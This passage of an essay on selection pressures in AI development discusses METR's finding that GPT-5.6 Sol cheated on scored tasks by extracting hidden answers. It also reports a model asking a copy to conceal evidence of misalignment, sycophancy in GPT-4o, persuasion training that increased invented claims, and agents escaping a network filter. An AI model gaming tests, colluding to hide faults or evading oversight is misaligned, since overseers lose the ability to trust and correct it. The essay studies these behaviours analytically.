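A June 2026 report by METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, is a good test of this advice. METR (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol software tasks with automated scoring to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead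 of solving the task. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it put code in intermediate submissions to expose information about the hidden tests.

The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
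| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the highest figure amounts to nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement, partly because the test set has too few long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

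The scoring was automated, but people had to decide what counted as cheating, and their decision changed the result by a factor of more than 20. If a developer allocated computing power in proportion to such scores, that decision would be a large part of the fitness function. Counting cheating as success would reward it directly, but even if it counted as failure, a program could still gain by cheating in ways that reviewers miss. Programs would then again benefit from deceiving human evaluators, which the automated test was supposed to make pointless.

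Harris's distinction holds up best where a high score is hard to get without doing the work. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so no reviewer has to judge whether the program solved the problem. Software tests are further from this ideal. GenProg "repaired" a sorting program by making it return an empty list. The tasks that people most want advanced AI to do, such as running a business or planning research, are even further from the ideal.

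METR's findings show that a capable system can already exploit an automated test often enough to make the score almost meaningless. Selection would need behavior like this to act on. But the findings concern one model at one time, so they don't show that cheating spread because it was rewarded. METR also thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, although METR says this didn't lead METR to change any conclusions.

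METR is somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Harris's formula supports this worry, because if developers keep the versions in which they find the fewest faults, hiding faults raises fitness as much as not having them.

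### A simulation with changing tests

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) tries several ways of testing simulated models. Each model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has one number for its effect on the test score and another for its true value to the world. Models that score well leave more copies. Eicher calls a belief "deceptive" if it raises the score but has negative value, whether or not it fools a person, so the term also covers what Harris would call reward hacking.

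With a fixed test and no mutation, the outcome depended mainly on how closely test scores correlated with true value. About 35% of beliefs in the final population were deceptive when there was no correlation, and none were when the correlation was perfect. How strongly the test score influenced reproduction changed how fast the population reached its final mix, but had little effect on the mix itself. In another version, Eicher drew beliefs from three clusters. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of them, deceptive beliefs made up 32% of the final population. Selection probably doesn't explain all of that increase, because some beliefs from the neutral cluster also meet the definition of deceptive.

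Eicher then let the evaluators respond, and compared each change with the original setup.

| Change | Share of deceptive beliefs | True value | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators get better at telling true value | Fell by 4.4 percentage points | Rose slightly, but perhaps by chance | Fell |
| Tests change to target common deceptive beliefs | No clear improvement reported | Fell | No clear change |
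| Both of these, with mutation | Fell by 8.7 percentage points | Rose | No clear change |

A developer whose models' test scores fall, as in the first row, may lose customers to one with laxer tests. The combined approach avoided the fall in scores. Eicher did not test the changes in pairs, so it isn't clear whether all three are necessary. The simulated beliefs are also only pairs of numbers that don't affect one another. Still, the simulation suggests modifying Harris's advice. An automated test may remove the incentive to charm a judge, but unless someone improves the test, selection will keep favoring any harmful traits the test rewards.

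### What the model leaves out

Harris lists several simplifications, including that the tree leaves out merging programs and reusing parts of earlier systems, so no lineage can adopt another's improvements. AI developers do both. Such sharing weakens selection, as Boudry and Friederich argue, and makes lineage exponents a poorer guide to which designs will become common. It could also help a population recover from an early change that put it on a worse branch, since programs there could incorporate improvements from the better one.

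The programs in the model don't compete strategically either. A program's fitness doesn't depend on which rivals it faces, so the model can't represent a rock-paper-scissors cycle like those in Core War. A program also can't change how it designs successors when the population changes, for example by giving them a way to expose deceptive rivals once these become common.

In the model, people and AI systems don't adapt to each other. In reality, customers who found out that a product had deceived them might abandon it and everything descended from it, which would turn a small advantage into a large loss. Regulators might demand better tests, and systems could learn what inspectors look for.

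The programs also can't communicate or form coalitions, which may be the most optimistic of the simplifications. A deceptive program in Harris's model has to fool its evaluators without help, but OpenAI reported incidents to METR in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

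## Language models selected for winning customers, votes and users

In Harris's model, programs multiply if they impress the people who allocate computing power, whether or not they deserve it. Audience approval changed actual language models in two cases from 2025. The first was an experiment with small models and simulated audiences. In the second, GPT-4o, a model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, became so flattering after an update that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

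### Pitches, speeches and posts

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) asked whether a language model becomes less honest when it learns to win over an audience. Moloch is an ancient god of child sacrifice, and a 2014 essay by Scott Alexander used the name for competition in which everyone gives up something they value to keep up with the others.

The experiment had three tasks. A model wrote a sales pitch from an Amazon product description, a campaign speech from a candidate's biography, or a social media post from a news article. The researchers instructed it to stay faithful to the source. They used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, two freely available models small enough to train on a single graphics processor. Training worked like this:

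1. The model writes two messages about the same product, candidate or article.
2. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays 20 characters, who comment on both messages and pick one. Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* is one of the sample characters.
3. The researchers keep the message that most characters picked and train the model to write more like it.
4. In a second version of the method, called text feedback, the model also learns to predict the characters' comments.

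Each task had 1,024 products, candidates or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. In the tests, the trained model competed against its untrained version, and GPT-4o checked every message for certain faults. The table gives the results for models trained with text feedback, which won slightly more contests on average than those trained with the simpler method.

| Task | Measure | Qwen | Llama |
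|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Contests won after training | 50.5% | 55.9% |
| | Pitches that misrepresent the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Contests won after training | 53.0% | 54.9% |
| | Speeches with populist language | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| | Speeches with numbers not in the source | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Contests won after training | 57.5% | 52.4% |
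| | Posts with numbers not in the source | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| | Posts that encourage unsafe or illegal acts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Harmful behavior increased in nine of the ten comparisons. In one pitch for a watch case, the trained model added that the material was silicone, which the description didn't mention. In a post about a bombing that killed at least 78 people, it put the death toll at 80. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which won more often after training and contained fewer invented numbers.

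### How much the harm grew

El and Zou summarize the sales result as a 6.3% increase in sales accompanied by a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The two figures come from different training methods, and the 14.0% rise amounts to only about three more misleading pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and its percentages work out to 18, 26 and 26 misleading pitches from the untrained Llama model and 28, 26 and 26 from the trained one. The difference between the models is hardly bigger than the variation between checks. Qwen's social media posts are much better evidence, since the number with invented figures rose from about 17 to 49 and barely varied between checks.

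"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here, covering only numbers that were missing from the source. The judge would therefore miss false claims that contained no numbers, and might flag a true figure from the model's training data. Its labels matched those of human checkers on 18 of 20 examples for four of the five faults, and on 16 of 20 for unsafe encouragement.

The false claims can't explain most of the rise in Llama's win rate. Its share of misleading pitches rose by 0.3 percentage points. Even if each of those extra pitches had turned an even chance of winning into a certain win, the win rate would have risen by less than 0.2 points, but it rose by 5.9. Unless the judge missed a lot of subtler exaggeration, the model improved mainly by writing better advertising, and a seller who removed the false claims would have kept nearly all of the gain.

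Competition also may not have caused all of the harm. Qwen misrepresented products about 40% more often after training with text feedback, although its sales barely improved. El and Zou didn't compare their models with one trained on randomly chosen messages, so some of the increase may be a side effect of training a model on its own writing.

### What simulated audiences leave out

El and Zou repeated the experiment with GPT-4o-mini playing an audience described only by demographic facts, such as age, income and education. The models again became more persuasive, and misrepresentation and populist language again increased. But invented numbers in speeches didn't increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. Part of the original pattern therefore depended on how the audience was described.

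El and Zou also showed 49 pairs of product descriptions to 38 people, who preferred the trained Llama model's description in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the simulated result. This is good evidence that persuasion learned from simulated customers works on real ones, but these people weren't spending their own money and didn't receive the products. Real customers can return a product, leave a bad review or buy elsewhere next time. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalize invented claims, which might reduce the harm.

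No direct replication seems to have appeared by October 2026, but researchers have studied similar behavior in other markets. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), agents trained to get the best deal for themselves became more deceptive, though the training didn't specifically reward deception. Their language stayed bland while their offers became bad enough that the other side should have walked away. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), bidding agents deceived by default. When the researchers explicitly allowed deception, the agents lied more but didn't win more.

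The results in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) fit a race to the bottom less well. Language models ran competing businesses and emailed each other, often making false claims that they could have checked. They did this more often when they were short of stock or had just received a misleading email. But these false claims became less common over time, and more capable models were no more likely to make them.

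### A flattering update

GPT-4o, which judged the messages in El and Zou's experiment, had itself learned from users' preferences. People involved in its training describe a method called "local user preference optimization" in a Wall Street Journal article that ziyunli quotes in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Versions that relied heavily on this data did little better on internal tests of science or reasoning, but users loved them. Engineers kept using the method for later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe.

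OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. The model then praised users extravagantly, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. AI researchers call this behavior sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as a model exploiting its evaluators' quirks to make its answers look better without improving them.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. No test before launch measured sycophancy. Users seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI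 launched it anyway. On the Sunday after the launch, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that the winning candidate, known internally as "HH", did well in A/B tests because users came back more often. It also reports that the head of ChatGPT treated return rates as the main measure of success, and that the team responsible for the model's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. The two accounts disagree about how clear the warning was, but in both, managers gave more weight to users' reactions than to testers' judgment.

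The New York Times also found nearly 50 people who had suffered mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital and three died. An update that lasted a few days can't have caused all of these cases, and the version OpenAI restored had problems with sycophancy too.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. This should reduce praise that users soon tire of, but it wouldn't necessarily help lonely or deluded users, who may stay satisfied with a chatbot that always agrees with them.

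### Training on feedback and choosing between finished models

OpenAI relied on users' reactions twice. During training, thumbs-up ratings made the model more likely to write the kind of reply people had liked. Before launch, the A/B test helped managers decide whether to release the finished version. Choosing between finished models changes which of them people use, but not the models themselves.

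Suppose users prefer a flattering reply to a plain one 55% of the time and have no preference between two replies of the same kind. A model flatters in a share p of its replies. As in El and Zou's simpler method, the developer collects pairs of replies, keeps the winners and trains the model to match them. If the training works perfectly, the new share is

p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.55 = p + 0.1 × p(1 − p)

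The first term covers pairs in which both replies flatter, and the second covers mixed pairs. A model that starts at 20% flatters in 21.6% of its replies after one round and in 80% after about 28 rounds. The ratio of flattering to plain replies grows by 10 or 11% per round, much like a variant that reproduces about 10% faster than its rival.

Now suppose the developer has two finished models, one that flatters in 20% of its replies and one that flatters in 60%. With the same users, the second wins 52% of direct comparisons. If the developer releases the second model, the share of flattering replies rises from 20% to 60% for every user in one step. Choosing between these two models can't raise the share above 60%, whereas repeated training can bring it close to 100%.

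Training on thumbs-up ratings and A/B testing both favor flattery because both depend on users' slight preference for it. An A/B test is therefore a poor check on a model trained with those ratings, since whatever earned good ratings in training will probably please the users in the test. The expert testers could notice the problem because they judged replies by a different standard. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) proposes judging AI agents partly by market outcomes such as whether users stay, which would have favored HH, and warns that agents might exploit those measures too.

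### The return of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that users protested and that some had become attached to the old model. OpenAI soon brought it back for paying subscribers. In a notice of January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) said it did so because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as developing creative ideas to another model, and because they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

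The same notice announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13, because only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Only paying subscribers could select a model, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026), so that figure understates GPT-4o's popularity among those who had a choice. If subscribers made up 5% of users, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. Some users tried to recreate the model rather than lose it, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (2026). OpenAI retired it on schedule, but business customers could use it in their custom chatbots until April 3, and software developers kept access, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

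The protest, GPT-4o's return and OpenAI's reasons are on record. It is a reasonable inference that users' attachment helped the model persist, because OpenAI mentions warmth, and because it retired GPT-4.1 and o4-mini on the same day but said that only GPT-4o deserved "special context". OpenAI hasn't said how much attachment mattered compared with the request for more time or the risk of losing subscribers. The version that people missed in August wasn't the April update, which OpenAI had withdrawn months earlier.

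Users' emotional reliance on a model could make it hard to switch off, much as a company's daily reliance does in Hendrycks's example. This reliance delayed GPT-4o's shutdown by about six months.

GPT-4o's manner has persisted after the model's removal from ChatGPT. OpenAI says that feedback from GPT-4o's users directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people choose a friendlier tone and adjust the warmth. Competition also played a part. The Decoder reports that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange", citing the greatest competitive pressure the company had ever seen. GPT-5 wasn't connecting with users, and OpenAI wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

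### The five conditions in both cases

| | El and Zou's models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | Messages from the same model | Replies in training, candidate updates, older and newer models |
| What successors inherited | The style of winning messages, through training | The trained network in updates; a warmer manner that OpenAI deliberately gave to later models |
| Who selected | Simulated characters | Users, and managers who watched users' reactions |
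| Did the advantage last? | Unknown, since no customer could discover a false claim | Warmth stayed popular, but blatant flattery caused a backlash within days |
| How many generations? | One round of training | A few updates and successors |
| Did anyone override the result? | No, and instructions to be truthful didn't prevent the harm | Yes, OpenAI withdrew the update and later retired the model |

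Variation and heredity are the easiest conditions to meet. A language model can write many different replies to the same prompt, and training passes on whatever the winning replies have in common. The biggest gap in the evidence is that El and Zou's experiment covers only one round of training, which can show the direction of a change but not where it would stop. For example, if invented claims became common enough for customers to distrust every pitch, those claims might no longer help win sales.

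Neither case shows that different companies' models end up alike. Qwen and Llama changed in the same direction on four of the five faults, but they had the same simulated audience. Fortune (2025) calls sycophancy an industry-wide concern and reports research suggesting that fully solving it would require substantial changes in how developers build and train models. Several companies could have the problem because they all use human ratings or imitate one another's methods, even if no company has failed for being too honest.

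GPT-4o also remained domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense, since OpenAI decided when to train, release and retire it. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on their tasks through OpenAI's commercial service, the service rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media tasks. People could stop harmful selection in these cases, but they did so unevenly and, with the April update, only after launch.

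### Buyers who care about reliability

People who ask a chatbot about a drug dose or a tax rule want a correct answer, so a company that supplies one has an advantage. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions in fields such as medicine, law and finance. In difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, inaccurate claims fell by 37.3%. Although users' praise can make a model more flattering, these figures, which are OpenAI's own, suggest that their complaints can make it more accurate. After the April failure, OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

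Harmless behavior can win in simulated markets too. *MemeEconomy* (2026) describes a tournament in which ten AI agents competed for points by choosing what to post in online communities. The agents that made the fewest harmful choices finished at the top, and nine of the ten would have earned more points without their harmful choices. But the agents didn't learn from losing points. Those in the lower half of the ranking made harmful choices about as often as those in the upper half, 37.8% of the time against 37.2%. An operator could still make harmful posts rarer by keeping the winners and replacing the losers.

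Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, tried to make AI sellers learn. Even with instructions to be honest, sellers under competitive pressure invented product features in 63 to 80% of listings. The website in the simulation can't check the products and sees only customers' complaints, some of them mistaken. It lowers a seller's reputation by

c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

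The website in Yang and colleagues' study penalizes a seller only when more than about 7.5% of its customers complain, so an honest seller loses nothing if 5% complain by mistake. Above that threshold, a seller with a perfect reputation loses about 4.6 times as much as one with the worst reputation for the same share of complaints. The penalty is larger because customers check a trusted seller's claims less carefully and so report fewer of its lies.

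Sellers with a lower reputation make fewer sales. When a seller's score fell, the researchers added a note to its instructions suggesting that it reconsider whatever might have hurt its reputation. Sellers then invented far fewer features, while sellers whose lies didn't affect their reputation kept inventing them. Explaining the reputation rule in the instructions wasn't enough to make sellers reason about their own mistakes in the same way.

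This remedy works when customers eventually discover a problem and care about it. A buyer whose "silicone" watch case turns out to be hard plastic has a reason to complain. But a user whose chatbot calls a bad business plan brilliant may give it a thumbs-up, and if the business fails a year later, may never connect the failure with the chatbot.

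## Safety commitments of competing AI developers

Customers can punish a company whose product disappoints them, but that doesn't undo a catastrophe the product has caused. Some AI developers have therefore promised to hold their systems back until they have made them safe. Whether a company keeps such a promise depends partly on its rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem as a single race in which teams can skip precautions to finish first.

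### A race in which safety costs speed

Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

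Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. That seldom makes up for a lack of skill when µ is 10, but it matters far more than skill when µ is 0.1.

Armstrong and colleagues calculate the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All n teams choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival winning. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is 1 or more, every team chooses total safety.

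If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take risks that stronger teams don't need to take.

If every team's capability is public, the only capability difference that matters is the leader's lead over the second team, Δ. The second team could catch up by cutting its safety to s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. Winning would then be worth s − Δ to the second team, while the leader's success would be worth s(1 − e) to it. The second team has no reason to catch up as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or total safety if Δ is larger than e.

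| What teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en, otherwise 0 |
| Their own capability | 1 − (µ × n)/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if µ < en − e + 1, otherwise (en − e + 1)^n / ((n + 1) × µ^n) |
| Everyone's capability | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ < e, otherwise the same plus (µ − e)^(n+1) / (e(n + 1) × µ^n) |

If five teams with µ = 2 and the maximum enmity of 1 know nothing, they choose s = 2/5, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The next table gives the other cases for µ = 2.

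| Teams | Enmity | Know nothing | Know their own capability | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 66.7% | 67.2% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44.4% | 45.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 18.8% | 22.9% |

Reducing enmity between teams always lowers the risk, and reducing the number of teams usually does. However, adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take chances and the best of five is seldom weak. The risk is always lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, since a team that doesn't know it is behind has less reason to take chances.

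Today's AI companies are closest to the last column because they publish test scores and sell their AI systems. The model predicts that such a company will be careful when it is well ahead and careless when a rival is close behind. The model's main weakness is that precautions in it only slow a team down and never win customers, attract staff or prevent lawsuits. It also describes foresight rather than selection, because the teams choose once, none goes bankrupt and the winner leaves no successors.

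### A pledge to pause, and its replacement

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, describes a commitment to pause development if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risks acceptable.

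Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. It separates the safeguards the company plans to adopt whatever others do from those it recommends for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. In an appendix, the company promises to slow down only in certain situations.

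| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model like its own | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary |
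| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" means, roughly, able to make two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year. The first promise closely resembles the equilibrium with public information, in which the leader uses its lead for safety work. But Anthropic does not promise to delay when the race is close and at least one competitor is careless, which is the most dangerous case in the model.

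Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either, and by the time a long laboratory trial ended, more powerful models were available. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, according to a RAND report, it is currently impossible to protect a model against theft by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic could have kept the pledge by defining its future safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

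A developer never has to keep a conditional promise if the condition is never met. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post, recalls Anthropic's first pledge to slow down, which applied only if every rival did the same. In June the author had written that Anthropic would never have to keep it, because at least one rival would never slow down. The same objection applies to the second promise in the table. The first promise in the table is harder to escape, but Anthropic itself judges whether its lead is still significant.

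### Pauses in the summer and autumn

Transformer headlined its article on the new policy *The end of voluntary pauses*. Six months later, OpenAI and Anthropic were both pausing work voluntarily.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. On September 20, an agent in training got around a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced a pause in all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

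Anthropic said in August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It had also held back its Mythos model from February to June, which chief executive Dario Amodei later estimated had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (Tech Trenches). Anthropic then moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He says the delay was meant to give Anthropic time to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment, and that no security incident prompted it. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi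 News, 2026) adds that the company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than a hundred others.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when pretraining starts. Anthropic's stock market prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors before Amodei presented it as safety leadership. New Claude models went on sale in September and November as usual. Tech Trenches does accept that something was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

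The pauses only partly fit the 2013 model. It predicts a delay of a few weeks by a company with a lead of a few months. But OpenAI stopped because its agents had broken into other people's computers, and a product that does that is hard to sell. Some precautions probably paid for themselves, which the model doesn't allow for.

### Attempts to slow every company

A company that fears being overtaken might slow down more if its rivals did too. An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" took up the idea in July, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, made it a plan in September. He had two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had sacrificed themselves for the group, much as members of a superorganism would. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He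 proposed three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so that others can verify their promises. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

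Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was also supportive, but that President Trump refused a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

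Evaluators would mainly report on safety, and companies need such reports before they can trust one another to slow down. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, more information makes a race more dangerous, but that result concerns information about capability. They also suggest agreements to leave a dangerous equilibrium, and warn that secrecy makes these agreements harder to reach.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic proposed slowing the race while it was winning. A leader might want a slower race to protect its position or because its lead gives it room to be careful, and outsiders would see the same behavior in both cases.

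On September 29, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the accord advocates steps similar to his first step, and that evaluators have begun work at Anthropic. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi says that Anthropic and OpenAI have both given evaluators less access than promised because they have intellectual property to protect.

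In that second essay, published on November 30, Amodei asked for a law that would require risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators, and would let authorities block the training or release of a model that failed safety standards. The law would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic would begin with a trial period of 14 days.

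### Whether any of this is selection

No careful AI company went out of business in 2026, so selection through company failure did not cause these changes. Anthropic dropped its pledge in anticipation of careful developers falling behind careless ones, a situation it feared but wrote had "not yet arisen". Imitation, by contrast, helped spread safety commitments. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar safety policies within months of its first one, and OpenAI matched Anthropic's offer to evaluators within days.

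Amodei calls this imitation a "race to the top". When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. This suggests competition for staff can reward caution, though thezvi points out that candidates may praise a practice mainly to get the job.

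Selection could still be at work more slowly, if careful companies grow less than careless ones. Different explanations predict different records.

| Explanation | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Selection | Companies that slow down lose revenue, funding or computing power to companies that don't, and lax practices spread because lax companies grow |
| Foresight | Policies change before any careful company has lost ground |
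| Imitation | A company copies a rival's policy without either of them shrinking |
| Public pressure | Careful and careless companies change together after an incident or a new law |

Anthropic's slower growth in 2026 is weak evidence that the market selects against safety commitments. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that the company's quarterly growth fell from 145% to 45% in the third quarter. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". However, thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the weak quarter mainly on models that customers disliked. He also says that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI, which was pausing its own training that summer. If restraint had lost customers, OpenAI should have suffered too.

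On Vercel, a platform for software developers, cheap models that anyone can download grew from 13% of text traffic in April to more than half in August, though Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. One such model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, so price alone may explain the change, even if the developers were equally cautious. To find selection against safety, a researcher would have to compare companies that offer similar models at similar prices but differ in whether they had slowed down.

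It is also too early to look for evidence of selection. If Anthropic starts training a model in January instead of November, the delay can't affect sales until the model would otherwise have been released. The effect could then be large, because more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old. If rivals that didn't delay gain customers around that date and keep them after Anthropic releases the delayed model, that would be evidence of selection.

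Anthropic's funding so far shows no sign that investors penalize caution. The company had raised about $141 billion by the end of June and still had about $131 billion. According to Tech Trenches, its shares rose by about 7% on the morning that Amodei's second essay appeared, but this is weak evidence because index funds had to buy the stock that day. Investors also can't easily replace managers who choose caution. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company run by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and a trust without a financial stake can elect most of the board. But Anthropic has also promised to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, nearly 13 years of revenue at its early 2026 pace, and it can't afford those bills if it falls behind competitors for long.

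### How long a company can wait alone

Unlike a single pause, which sets a company back once, a rule that delays every new model makes it fall further behind each time. Selection requires this kind of persistent disadvantage.

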